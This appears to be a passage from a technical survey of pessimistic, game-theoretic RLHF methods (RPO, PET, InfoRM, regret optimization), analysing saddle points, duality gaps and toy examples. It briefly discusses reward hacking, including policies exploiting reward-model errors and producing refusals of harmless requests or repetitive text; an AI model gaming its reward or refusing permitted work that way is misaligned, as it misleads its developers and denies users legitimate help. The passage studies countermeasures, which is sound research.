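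## Schemes that remove one of the two players

Alternating updates are unnecessary if a formula gives one player's best response, because the other player then has a single function to optimise. In the max-min problem the reward model moves second, so substituting a formula for the worst-case reward does not change the problem. Substituting a formula for the best policy reverses the order and gives the min-max problem, and the resulting policy is the max-min policy only under extra conditions.

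### One loss in place of the game

With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, the best policy against a reward $r$ is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\tau}$. Putting that policy back into the penalised value gives

$$\max_\pi\big[V_r(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] = \tau\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log Z_r(q)\big], \qquad Z_r(q) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(q,a)/\tau}\big],$$

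so only the reward model is left:

$$\min_r\;\; \tau\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log Z_r(q)] - V_r(\pi_{\text{base}}) + \beta L(r).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy whose value the game subtracts. It may be the reference policy or another one. Nobody can compute $Z_r$ over all possible texts, but Liu and colleagues get rid of it by writing the reward in terms of its own best policy, $r = \tau\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\log Z_r$. The two $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, and what remains is a loss for the policy alone:

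$$\min_\pi\;\; -\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid q)\big] + \beta\,L\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big).$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the baseline's responses, and the second is the DPO loss. This method is Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Training needs no separate reward model and no samples from the current policy. SPAC's change of variables gives a similar loss, but SPAC compares the policy with its previous version and repeats the step over several rounds.

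The imitation term replaces the adversary. In the game with the uncompared third answer, C, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the shares of A and B, so it does not constrain C's share. With the reference as the baseline, the imitation term is smallest when C keeps the reference's share of one third, whatever that ratio is. The max-min policy also gives C one third.

In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) arrive at essentially the same loss by adding the value of a reward's best policy to the likelihood. They flip the sign of that term to explore when new comparisons can still be collected.

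The choice of baseline can determine whether the pessimism has any effect. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses from the dataset as the baseline. C never occurs among those, so the loss drives its share to zero. With two answers, if A wins 80% of comparisons, then 80% of the preferred responses are A. At $\tau = 1$, the imitation term and the DPO term are then both minimized when the policy gives A 80% of the time, so the pessimism has no effect at any β. With the reference as the baseline, the policy at $\beta = 1$ gives A 65% of the time.

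### A worst-case reward that every policy answers equally well

Without the KL penalty, the formula for the best policy simplifies to always giving the response with the highest reward. Fitting the min-max reward and then training the best policy against it fails in the two-answer game with an 80% preference and $\beta = 1$.

If the reward model is fixed first, it is chosen to minimise $|d|/2 + L(d)$. The slope is $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.8 = 0.2$ just above $d = 0$ and $-0.5 + 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.8$ just below it, so the minimum is at $d = 0$, with a value of 0.693. This equals the max-min value, so exchanging max and min doesn't change the value here, but every policy gets the same reward at $d = 0$.

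| Policy | Relative value at $d=0$ | Worst case of $f$ | True relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.611 | 0.69 |
| A 80% of the time | 0 | 0.693 | 0.42 |
| Reference | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | −0.851 | −0.69 |

"Always B" is as good a best response to this reward as the max-min policy, although people preferred A four times out of five. Because the max-min and min-max values are equal, the max-min policy is guaranteed to be among the best responses to the min-max reward, but it need not be the only one. It is the only policy to which the reward is also a best response, since that requires $\sigma(d) = 0.8 - x$, which holds at $d = 0$ only for $x = 0.3$. A developer who keeps the reward but discards the policy it was fitted against loses the information that distinguishes the max-min policy from the other best responses.

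The same difficulty arises at larger β. If the max-min policy mixes several responses, the saddle-point reward has to score them equally, since otherwise the policy would gain by dropping the lower-scoring ones. The reward therefore does not determine the proportions of the mix. With the third answer, the min-max reward at any β above 10/9 scores A, which people liked, above B, and gives C, which nobody has judged, the same score as A. Raising C to A's level increases the score of the reference, which gives C a third of the time, and leaves the best response's score unchanged. The max-min policy gives A two thirds of the time and C one third, but always giving C is an equally good best response to this reward.

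### What the KL penalty restores

The proof by Liu and colleagues uses the penalty only to make the best response unique. Let $\hat r$ be the min-max reward and $\hat\pi$ the max-min policy. If the min-max and max-min values are equal, the duality gap of the pair is zero. The gap is a sum of two non-negative parts, one for each player, so both parts are zero and $\hat\pi$ is a best response to $\hat r$. With the penalty, the best response is unique because the penalised value equals a constant minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reweighted reference policy. So the policy computed from $\hat r$ must be $\hat\pi$.

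A unique solution can still be sensitive to small errors in the fitted reward. The table gives the solution of the KL-penalised game at $\beta = 1$ with the reference as the baseline, and the best response to a fitted reward with an error of 0.1 in $d$ in B's favour.

| KL weight τ | $d$ at the saddle point | Share of A | Share of A after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.064 | 78% | 33% |
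| 0.1 | 0.121 | 77% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 70% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.619 | 65% | 63% |

A weak penalty keeps the policy near the max-min policy of the original game, but the policy then depends on tiny differences in the reward, which the best response multiplies by $1/\tau$. A strong penalty is robust but moves the policy further from the original solution. RPO largely avoids amplifying reward differences because it adjusts the policy's probabilities directly instead of fitting $d$ first.

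The penalty also has to be part of the game when the reward is fitted. Adding it afterwards does not help, because at the unpenalised solution $d = 0$ a KL-penalised policy stays at the reference for any τ.

Exchanging max and min also requires the reward class to be close enough to convex, and a KL penalty does not help satisfy this condition. For any two reward models in the class, some third one must do at least as well for the adversary as their average does, against every policy at once. In RPO, the rewards are the functions $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that the language model can express. Averaging two such rewards corresponds to taking the geometric mean of two policies and renormalising, and a network with a fixed architecture may not be able to represent the result.

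The single loss can return a confident policy with no evidence, even when each reward has a unique best response. Suppose there are no comparisons and the reward model can express only $d = 3$ and $d = -3$. With $\tau = 1$, the two are equally good for a reward model that moves first. The best response to $d = 3$ gives A 95% of the time, and the best response to $d = -3$ gives B 95% of the time. Either policy has a worst case of −1.86 including the KL penalty, while the reference has a worst case of zero.

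### RPO in practice

Liu and colleagues trained two series of models of about seven billion parameters, once with DPO and once with RPO, keeping all other settings the same. They set $\eta = 1/\beta$ to 0.005, a consistency weight of 200, so the adversary is weak. For each comparison, DPO pulls the preferred response up with a strength equal to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong order, which starts at 0.5. The imitation term adds a constant 0.005. The two are equal only when the preferred response is 5.3 points ahead.

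The term still had a visible effect. DPO is known to lower the probability of preferred responses during training, and under RPO it stayed notably higher. On 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time in one series and 54% in the other. With so few prompts, the standard error is about four points, so neither result is clear by itself. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, RPO scored 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 in one series and 7.92 to 7.69 in the other.

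Xu and colleagues found the opposite, with DPO ahead of RPO. They ran the published RPO code on a one-billion-parameter summarisation model, and over two random seeds an AI judge preferred RPO's summaries to human ones 33.6% of the time, against 37.5% for DPO. On a task of writing positive continuations of film reviews, RPO scored 93.1 and DPO 95.0. Since RPO becomes DPO when the imitation weight is zero, a better-tuned weight should have at least matched DPO, so the result mainly shows that the weight does not transfer between tasks.

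### PET: best-of-n sampling as the policy

Xu and colleagues object to the KL penalty because it rules out good policies that are far from the reference. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), replaces the policy with best-of-$n$ sampling from a fixed base model, so the policy needs no training. Among all policies that pick from $n$ samples according to some reward model, picking by $r$ is an exact best response to $r$, because no other choice from the same samples scores higher under $r$.

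PET starts from the ordinary fitted reward model and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and comparisons from the dataset.
2. For each prompt, sample $n$ responses from the base model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Sample one response from the reference policy.
4. Compute the difference between the two scores, add β times the preference loss, and take one gradient step on the reward model.

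The gradient in the last step treats the chosen response as fixed. This is correct by the envelope argument, because a small change in the reward model changes which response is chosen only where the scores are already tied. PET then freezes the reward model, and developers can optimise a policy against it using best-of-n sampling or PPO.

In the two-answer game at $\beta = 1$, best-of-64 almost always gives A if $d > 0$ and B if $d < 0$. Each step then lowers $d$ by 0.2 times the learning rate when it is positive and raises it by 0.8 times the learning rate when it is negative, so $d$ hovers around zero and is positive in four steps out of five. Averaged over the run, the policy gives A 80% of the time, which is exactly the max-min policy. But PET returns the last reward model, so if training stops at a random step, a policy that maximises this frozen reward always gives A in four cases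 out of five and always gives B in the fifth. In the three-answer game at larger β, such a policy always gives the uncompared answer C in about one case out of three.

### The step that needs a saddle point

Xu and colleagues' theorem bounds the shortfall $V_{r^\star}(\pi) - V_{r^\star}(\hat\pi)$ of the best-of-n policy $\hat\pi$ for the min-max reward $\hat r$ against any other best-of-n policy $\pi$ that the data cover. The bound resembles Liu and colleagues', with β growing like $\sqrt N$, but it has no KL term, so Xu and colleagues present it as tighter.

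The proof follows Liu and colleagues', but it starts from a different policy. Theirs is the max-min policy, and their theorem about its shortfall does not need the exchange of max and min. The proof for PET uses the inequality

$$f(\hat\pi, \hat r) \;\le\; f(\hat\pi, r^\star),$$

which means that $\hat r$ is at least as bad for $\hat\pi$ as the true reward is. At a saddle point this is true. Solving the min-max problem gives only

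$$f(\hat\pi,\hat r) = \max_\pi f(\pi,\hat r) \;\le\; \max_\pi f(\pi, r^\star),$$

where the right-hand side lets the policy adapt to $r^\star$. The set of best-of-n policies is not convex, because a mixture of two of them is usually not a third, so the usual minimax theorem doesn't supply the missing saddle point. And if one exists, $\hat\pi$ still has to be the right one among the tied best responses.

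The three-answer game gives a counterexample to the theorem. Let the true rewards be 1.39 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C, with unlimited comparisons of A and B and none involving C. The min-max reward scores A and C equally and B lower. Best-of-64 sampling from the reference policy under this reward gives a policy $\hat\pi$ that picks A and C about half the time each. Its expected true reward is −0.81, compared with −0.54 for the reference. The reference is itself the best-of-n policy for a constant reward, and its coverage coefficient is zero, so the theorem implies that the shortfall of $\hat\pi$ relative to it vanishes with more data. Instead, the shortfall stays at 0.27. The max-min policy has an expected true reward of −0.08.

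This shows that the guarantee needs an extra assumption, and that the KL term Xu and colleagues removed as unnecessary had helped support it. It does not show that PET's rewards are bad in practice.

### PET's results

On the Reddit summarisation task, PET used $n = 64$ and $\beta = 10$. The table shows how often the AI judge preferred the model's summary to the human one, for PPO on the ordinary reward and PPO on the fine-tuned reward.

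| Reward | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Unpenalised PPO collapsed on the ordinary reward but not on PET's, which is strong evidence that the fine-tuning removed errors PPO would otherwise have exploited. Xu and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model predicts the comparisons about as well as the ordinary one, so the fine-tuning must have changed the reward mostly where the comparisons give little information about it.

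PET improves only slightly, though, on KL-penalised PPO with the ordinary reward, averaging 41.4% over two seeds against 40.5%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to those of KL-penalised PPO 57% of the time and to DPO's 51% of the time. On film reviews, PET scored 98.3 in the main run against DPO's 95.0, but PET's two-seed average of 96.1 implies a score of about 93.9 in the other run, below DPO's.

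Even with a saddle point, the theorem would not cover the best of these policies, because PPO produced it. Best-of-64 can make no response more than 64 times as likely as the base model does, so its KL divergence from that model is at most $\log 64 \approx 4.2$. The unpenalised PPO policy ended with a KL divergence of 114 from the reference. The comparison is rough, because the reference is the base model sampled at a lower temperature. PET trained the reward model to be pessimistic about a small neighbourhood, and PPO then moved the policy far outside it. The reward model still held up, but this is an empirical finding from one small model and one summarisation dataset.

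Best-of-n sampling, the case the theory covers, improved more clearly. With 16 to 128 samples, it won 36.6% to 39.2% of comparisons using the PET reward and 28.4% to 34.2% using the ordinary reward.

### A formula for the worst reward

Removing the reward model keeps the order of moves, so neither the exchange of max and min nor a unique best response is necessary. The price is a restriction on how the reward can vary. Suppose $r_w(q,a) = w\cdot\psi(q,a)$, where $\psi$ is the representation in the reward model's last layer and stays fixed. Let $\hat w$ be the fitted weights, and let the adversary choose any $w$ in an ellipsoid around them, $(w-\hat w)^\top\Lambda\,(w-\hat w)\le\rho^2$. With $g = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\psi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\psi]$ for the difference in average representation, the relative value is $w\cdot g$, and its minimum over the ellipsoid is

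$$\hat w\cdot g \;-\; \rho\sqrt{g^\top\Lambda^{-1}g}.$$

The policy then maximises this one function, which is concave in the response probabilities. The square root penalises moving the average representation in directions where the weights are uncertain. If $\Lambda$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed preference loss and $\rho^2 = 2\zeta$, the ellipsoid approximates the constraint set of Zhan and colleagues near the fitted reward. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) builds on a confidence region of this kind.

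The approximation is decent in the two-answer game. If A wins 80% of $N$ comparisons, $\Lambda = 0.16N$ and the policy's worst case is $1.386\,x - \rho|x|/(0.4\sqrt N)$. For $\zeta = 3$, the policy switches from the reference to "always A" at 20 comparisons, compared with 16 under the exact constraint. Replacing the constraint with a quadratic penalty at $\beta = 1$ gives $1.386\,x - 3.125\,x^2$, which is largest at a 72% share of A instead of 80%. Both errors make the policy more cautious here, because the true preference loss rises faster than its quadratic approximation as $d$ falls towards zero.

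The method has two limitations for language models. First, if some direction has no comparisons, $\Lambda$ is not invertible and the penalty is infinite. One then has to add a constant to the diagonal of $\Lambda$, and that constant determines how strongly the policy avoids responses that differ in that direction. Second, the worst-case weights, $\hat w - \rho\,\Lambda^{-1}g/\sqrt{g^\top\Lambda^{-1}g}$, depend on the whole policy through $g$, so the reward changes as the policy does. The policy can therefore still oscillate if it takes large steps, even though a formula replaces the adversary's training.

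### A fixed penalty for each response

Charging each response separately makes the reward stand still. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this in a reward model that they call InfoRM. An *information bottleneck* in its training squeezes each response into a short vector $s$ and discards what does not help to predict preferences. They compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors over the supervised model's responses, and PPO then maximises

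$$r(s) - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

The square root is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points in units of the cloud's spread. Miao and colleagues regard the penalty as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in this space. The ellipsoid formula confirms this for a reward that is linear in $s$, because the penalised score is then, up to a constant, the lowest that any weights in an ellipsoid with $\Lambda = \Sigma$ and $\rho = \gamma$ could give to that response. InfoRM's scoring head is a small nonlinear network, so the equivalence is approximate.

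But $\Sigma$ is computed from the supervised model's responses, not from the comparisons. In a game with a few answers and a representation that fully separates them, an answer with reference probability $p$ lies at distance $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 0.33 for an answer given 90% of the time and 9.9 for one given 1% of the time. In the three-answer game every answer lies at $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is the same for the uncompared C as for A and B, and the policy follows the fitted reward. Like a KL penalty, the distance penalty discourages departures from the reference. Its advantage is that it does not further penalize a newly worded response whose representation resembles that of common ones, whereas a KL penalty depends on the wording itself.

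Miao and colleagues tested this on four models of seven or eight billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. All the policies used InfoRM's reward. On helpfulness prompts, the policy with the distance penalty beat the one with a KL penalty in 51% to 62% of cases and lost in 13% to 17%, and the rest were ties. Against a policy with no penalty, it won 26% to 32% and lost 19% to 28%, so most of its advantage over KL on these prompts comes from avoiding the drop in performance that the KL penalty causes. The distance penalty itself mattered more on harmlessness prompts, where the policy using it won 35% to 44% against no penalty and lost 16% to 20%, while its margin over KL shrank to a few points.

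Responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking, such as refusals of harmless requests or repetitive text, lay far from the supervised model's responses in InfoRM's representation. In an ordinary reward model's representation, the outliers were more scattered and often were not hacked responses. The penalty therefore probably depends on the bottleneck and would not work with an arbitrary reward model.

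## How far an approximate saddle point is from the max-min policy

None of the training schemes described so far ends exactly at a saddle point. The duality gap of the final policy and reward model bounds how far the policy's worst-case value falls below that of the max-min policy. This bound has a short proof that doesn't require convexity, but the gap is hard to measure for neural networks because computing each of its two terms requires finding a global optimum.

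### A small gap is enough

Let $w(\pi) = \min_r f(\pi,r)$ be the worst case of a policy, so that the max-min policy $\pi_{\text{mm}}$ is the one with the highest $w$. Suppose training returns a policy $\tilde\pi$ and a reward model $\tilde r$ with duality gap $\varepsilon$, which means that $\max_\pi f(\pi,\tilde r) = w(\tilde\pi) + \varepsilon$. Then for every policy $\pi$,

$$w(\pi) \;\le\; f(\pi,\tilde r) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'} f(\pi',\tilde r) \;=\; w(\tilde\pi) + \varepsilon.$$

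The first inequality holds because $\tilde r$ is one of the reward models that the minimum in $w(\pi)$ ranges over, and the second because $\pi$ is one of the policies. Taking $\pi = \pi_{\text{mm}}$ gives $w(\tilde\pi) \ge w(\pi_{\text{mm}}) - \varepsilon$, so the worst-case value of $\tilde\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

The limit on how far the policy can fall below the reference by people's true preferences weakens by the same amount:

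$$V_{r^\star}(\tilde\pi) - V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; -\beta\,\big[L(r^\star) - L(\hat r)\big] - \varepsilon.$$

The gap $\varepsilon$ is measured in reward points. A lead of 0.1 points raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%, so a gap of 0.1 is small for most purposes.

The lemma applies only to the policy in the pair, not to every best response to $\tilde r$. In the earlier example, the reward model $d = 0$ is exactly right, but "always B" is still one of the best responses to it.

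The gap also measures worst-case performance, and the policy's shares of A and B can differ from the max-min policy's by more than the gap. With an 80% preference for A and $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the policy gives A between about 73% and 87% of the time, while the max-min policy gives it 80% of the time.

The gap can greatly overstate the shortfall. The reference policy paired with the fitted reward $d = 1.386$ has a gap of 0.69, because always giving A would earn that much more under this reward. But the reference policy's worst-case value is only 0.19 below the best worst-case value any policy achieves.

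The chain of inequalities also shows that the gap is at least the min-max value minus the max-min value, so it cannot reach zero in games where the two values differ. In the two-answer game, for example, the best-of-64 policies that PET uses can only give A almost always, give B almost always, or copy the reference. The highest worst-case value among the three is 0.611, from giving A almost always, while the min-max value is 0.693. Every pair therefore has a gap of at least 0.082, including any pair that contains the best of the three policies.

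In the earlier game $f = x\,d + 0.05\,x^2 + 0.125\,d^2$, gradient steps settle at $x = d = 0$. This is not a saddle point, but $x = 0$ is still the max-min policy, because the reward model's best response to $x$ is $d = -4x$, which makes the worst case $-1.95\,x^2$. The gap at $x = d = 0$ is 0.0125, the smallest possible in this game.

### An undertrained adversary flatters the policy

The gap is the sum of a *policy part*, which is how much the best policy could still gain against $\tilde r$, and a *reward part*, which is how much further the best adversary could lower the value of $\tilde\pi$. Training logs contain only $f(\tilde\pi,\tilde r)$, which exceeds the worst-case value of $\tilde\pi$ by the reward part.

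Suppose a policy trains on the fitted reward until it always gives A. The logged objective is $0.5 \times 1.386 + 0.500 = 1.194$. The policy's true worst case is 0.611, and no policy has a worst case above 0.693. The policy half of the saddle-point gap is zero because "always A" is a best response to the fitted reward, so the policy's training looks complete.

More adversary training closes the difference slowly. In the table, the reward model starts at the fitted reward and takes gradient steps of size 0.1 at $\beta = 1$ while the policy stays fixed.

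| Adversary's training | Objective for "always A" | Objective for A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| 10 steps | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 50 steps | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Best response | 0.61 | 0.69 |

After 10 steps the objective still ranks the two policies in the wrong order, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest logged objective would choose the policy with the lower worst-case value. The objective can rise because the policy improved or because the adversary weakened, and the log alone does not show which.

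The theorems for SPAC and APPO tolerate some undertraining of the adversary. Their proofs use its optimality only to show that the reward model in each round reaches an objective value no higher than the true reward's. If the model's value is $\delta_t$ above the true reward's in round $t$, the bound on the shortfall grows by the average of the $\delta_t$. So the adversary only has to match the true reward's value, which is easier than finding the global minimum. But that value is unknown, and only a global minimum is certain to be no higher.

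### Why training rarely certifies a small gap

The reward half requires minimising the reward model's loss over all its weights. The loss is convex in the scores but not in the weights, so a training run can stall above the minimum and still look finished. Suppose the reward model can lower A's lead, $d$, only through one unit of the network, so that $d = 1.386 - \max(0,\theta)$. If $\theta$ starts at −1, the gradient is zero, so $\theta$ stays there and the estimated worst case for "always A" is 1.194. If $\theta$ starts at 1, training reaches $\theta = 2.23$ and the true worst case of 0.611.

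The policy half is a search problem. Without a KL penalty, the best policy against a fixed reward gives the highest-scoring text for each prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ texts of 200 tokens, and reinforcement learning samples a tiny fraction of them. Tamber and colleagues could raise the scores of most rejected responses above those of the chosen ones with small edits, so high-scoring texts exist outside the usual samples. PET avoids the search by using best-of-n sampling, so its policy half is zero by construction, but only compared with other best-of-n policies.

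A near-zero gradient does not guarantee either half. For example, if a policy network in the two-answer game gives B 99.9% of the time, the adversary's best response is $d = 3$, and the gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is $0.999 \times 0.001 \times 3$, or about 0.003. Most stopping rules would stop there, although the policy's worst case is −0.85.

Theory for nonconvex games therefore focuses on local solutions. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) defines a local solution for games where one player moves first. The follower's response must be the best one nearby, and the leader must not gain from a small move once the follower adjusts. The paper shows that if the follower's steps are far larger than the leader's, the points where GDA can settle are these local solutions, apart from degenerate cases. This supports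 training the reward model faster than the policy. The paper also shows that the global solution need not be one of the local ones.

*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) gives the number of gradient computations needed to reach a point where the worst-case objective has a gradient of size at most $\epsilon$. The number grows like $1/\epsilon^2$ if the follower's problem is strongly convex. If the problem is only convex, it grows like $1/\epsilon^6$, and the result is for a smoothed version of the objective. Halving $\epsilon$ then takes 64 times as many computations instead of four times as many. A preference loss has no curvature in directions that no comparison covers, so the slower rate applies even when the reward is linear in its weights. Neither rate applies to a neural reward model, because the follower's problem is not convex.

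Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that, for general smooth objectives with constraints that link the two players, finding even an approximate local solution is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, which has no known efficient algorithm.

### What the theorems assume and what the experiments ran

The table compares the conditions of each theorem with the corresponding experiment.

| Method | Condition | Theorem | Experiment |
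|---|---|---|---|
| SPAC | Consistency weight | Grows like $\sqrt n$ | 1, with a log-sigmoid around the adversarial part |
| SPAC | Reward step | Exact minimum in every round | Two passes over 20,000 prompts |
| SPAC | Policy returned | Uniform mixture of all rounds | The single model after each of three rounds |
| SPAC | Policy class | Every policy the exponential update can reach | One network of seven billion parameters |
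| APPO | Consistency weight | Constant above $C_{\text{TR}}$ | 0.03 on the adversarial part |
| APPO | Reward step | Exact minimum in every round | One gradient step per policy step |
| APPO | Policy returned | Uniform mixture of all rounds | Average success rate of the last five checkpoints |
| APPO | Policy class | Exact exponential update over finitely many actions | Neural policy with continuous actions |
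| PET | Consistency weight | Grows like $\sqrt N$ | 10 |
| PET | Reward training | Exact solution of the min-max problem | One gradient step per batch, one pass over the data |
| PET | Policy returned | Best-of-n for the exact solution | Best-of-n and PPO for the last reward model |
| PET | Policy class | Best-of-n policies only | Best-of-n, and a network trained with PPO |

The weights in the table can be compared only after accounting for how each method scales its loss. Ji and colleagues average both parts of SPAC's loss over the data, in the theorem and in the code, so their weight means the same thing in both, with the log-sigmoid as the only complication.

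APPO's theorem sums the adversarial term over all $H$ steps of a trajectory, but Kang and Oh's practical version averages it over single steps. If a 25-step segment counts as the whole trajectory, their 0.03 corresponds to a consistency weight of about 830 on the theorem's scale, rather than 33. This weight satisfies the condition $\beta > C_{\text{TR}}$ if the optimal policy makes each of the 25 actions at most 31% more likely than the reference policy does. It is unknown whether the optimal policy stays within that limit on the robot tasks.

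Xu and colleagues define PET's preference loss as a sum over the $N$ comparisons, but the noise term in their proof is divided by $N$, which fits an average. The theorem makes sense only with the average, because a weight that grows like $\sqrt N$ would be $N$ times too large for a sum. In the two-answer game with 100 comparisons, a weight of $\beta = 5$ on the sum equals a weight of 500 on the average loss, and the best adversary against "always A" would lower $d$ by only 0.006.

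Even then, the weight of 10 is hard to reconcile with the theorem. For rewards between −3 and 3 and 10,000 comparisons, the formula gives a weight of about 9,100 divided by the square root of a log term that measures the size of the reward class. This equals 10 if the log term is about 820,000, which is not absurd for a neural network. But the theorem's bound on the shortfall would then be at least 2,400 reward points, when any two policies can differ by at most six.

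The easiest of the theoretical objects to reconstruct is SPAC's uniform mixture, which includes the starting model. If a developer picked one of the four models at random for each benchmark question, the expected average score would be $(60.10 + 63.05 + 64.35 + 64.47)/4 = 63.0$, compared with 64.5 for the last model and 62.0 for DPO. If the theorem's other conditions held, its guarantee would apply to this mixture, which scores lower than the last model.

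APPO reports the average success rate of five checkpoints, which equals the success rate of a policy that picks one of the five at random before each attempt. This policy resembles the mixture in APPO's theorem, but it includes only the checkpoints from the last five of 50 evaluations, while the theorem's mixture also includes the early policies.

A low preference loss does not show that PET's adversary finished training. Because the fine-tuned reward model still fits the comparisons about as well as the original, Xu and colleagues conclude that it is the most pessimistic model among those that fit so well. This follows if fine-tuning reached the exact solution, but a reward model that had barely moved would also fit the comparisons equally well. They fine-tuned the reward model for a single pass at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, a hundredth of PPO's. The change in PPO's behaviour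 shows that the reward did move in a useful way, but not how far it was from the worst case.

### Estimating the gap

The gap of a finished run can be estimated by attacking each player separately.

1. Freeze the policy. Train new reward models to minimise the game objective against it, from several starting points such as the final adversary, the ordinary fitted reward model and the untrained base model. Keep the lowest objective found.
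2. Freeze the final reward model. Train new policies to maximise their score under it, again from several starting points, and also try best-of-n sampling with a large $n$. Keep the highest objective found.
3. Subtract the first number from the second.

This estimate is a lower bound on the true gap, because the searches can't find an objective below the true minimum or above the true maximum. A large estimate therefore proves that the pair is far from a saddle point, but a small one may only mean that the searches were weak. In the example with "always A" and the fitted reward, the estimate would be 0.21 after 10 steps of adversary training and 0.53 after 50, while the true gap is 0.58.

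The scores for the final subtraction have to come from fresh responses. A reward model trained on a fixed batch of policy responses can assign low scores to those particular texts without scoring the policy lower in general. The estimate would then no longer be a guaranteed lower bound on the true gap. The preference comparisons can be reused, because the game defines its preference loss on them. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point, 10,000 fresh responses each from the policy and the reference give the relative value a standard error of 0.014, which is precise enough to detect a gap of 0.08.

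Training a new adversary against the averaged policy is easier than deploying that policy. Developers only need to save a batch of responses from each checkpoint and train the adversary on the pooled responses. They don't need to keep the checkpoints, because the relative value of a mixture is the average of its members' relative values. This would be practical for SPAC, which already generates 20,000 responses per round.

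The reward half of the gap can be computed exactly if the adversary may change only the last layer of the reward model. The adversary's loss is then convex in the weights, so standard methods can be used to find the global minimum and verify that it is one. For best-of-n policies the policy half is zero, so the reward half is the whole gap. However, this restricted adversary cannot exploit errors in the earlier layers.

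Neither Ji and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report an estimate of this kind for their language models, and Kang and Oh report none for their robot policies. The published evidence consists of benchmark scores, win rates and success rates, which measure quality rather than distance from the max-min policy.

Xu and colleagues nearly carried out the second step when they ran PPO without a penalty against PET's frozen reward model. They do not report the difference between the resulting policy's average score under that reward and the best-of-64 policy's, which would have shown how much the best-of-n class leaves unexploited.

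### Whether the max-min policy is the right target

A policy further from the max-min policy can still have a higher true value. In the 80% example at $\beta = 1$, "always A" has the higher true relative value (0.69 against 0.42), although its worst case is 0.08 lower. The *over-pessimism* objection is that optimising the worst case gives up likely gains to guard against unlikely rewards.

In Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the proposed alternative is to minimise the worst-case *regret*. The regret of a policy under a reward is how far it falls short of the best policy for that same reward. For each prompt, their adversary may change the learned scores $\hat r$ of the possible responses by at most $\delta$ in total, and the policy solves

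$$\min_\pi\; \max_{\|s-\hat r\|_1\le\delta}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} V_s(\pi') - V_s(\pi)\Big].$$

Maximising worst-case value protects against rewards under which the policy's own value is low, whereas minimising regret protects only against rewards under which another policy would have done much better.

The inner maximum has a closed form. The adversary uses its whole budget to raise the reward of a single response, the one with the highest value of $\hat r(q,a) - \delta\,\pi(a\mid q)$. This response scores well, but the policy rarely gives it. In the policy gradient, the correction amounts to a bonus on that response's reward, so the method spreads probability over several high-scoring responses instead of penalising unfamiliar ones.

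In the two-answer game with fitted reward $\hat d$, the regret-minimising policy always gives A when $\delta \le \hat d$, and gives A with probability $\tfrac12 + \hat d/(2\delta)$ when $\delta$ is larger. The max-min policy switches abruptly from always giving A to an even split at $\delta = \hat d$. The table uses $\hat d = 1.386$.

| Adversary's budget δ | Share of A, worst-case regret | Share of A, worst-case value |
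|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 85% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 57% | 50% |

The evidence comes from one benchmark, which uses a held-out "gold" reward model in place of human opinion. Peak gold reward was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO, and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method. GRPO and PPO, which are ordinary training methods without any robustness, therefore beat the pessimistic worst-case-value method.

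These are peak values, and a developer without the gold model would not know when to stop training. The result is also weaker evidence about SPAC or PET than it appears to be, because Wang and colleagues give the adversary the same budget for every prompt and let it change the scores of well-compared responses as easily as those of responses nobody has judged. A preference loss allows large changes only to scores that the comparisons do not constrain.

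The objection also applies to the hard constraint of Zhan and colleagues. Suppose A won eight of 10 comparisons. With a tolerance of $\zeta = 3$, the admissible values of $d$ run from −0.32 to the upper limit of 3. Because some of these values favour B, the max-min policy stays at the reference. Minimising worst-case regret over the same set gives a policy that chooses A $3/3.32$, or 90%, of the time. That policy gains 0.56 over the reference if A's true lead is 1.386, and loses 0.13 if it is −0.32.

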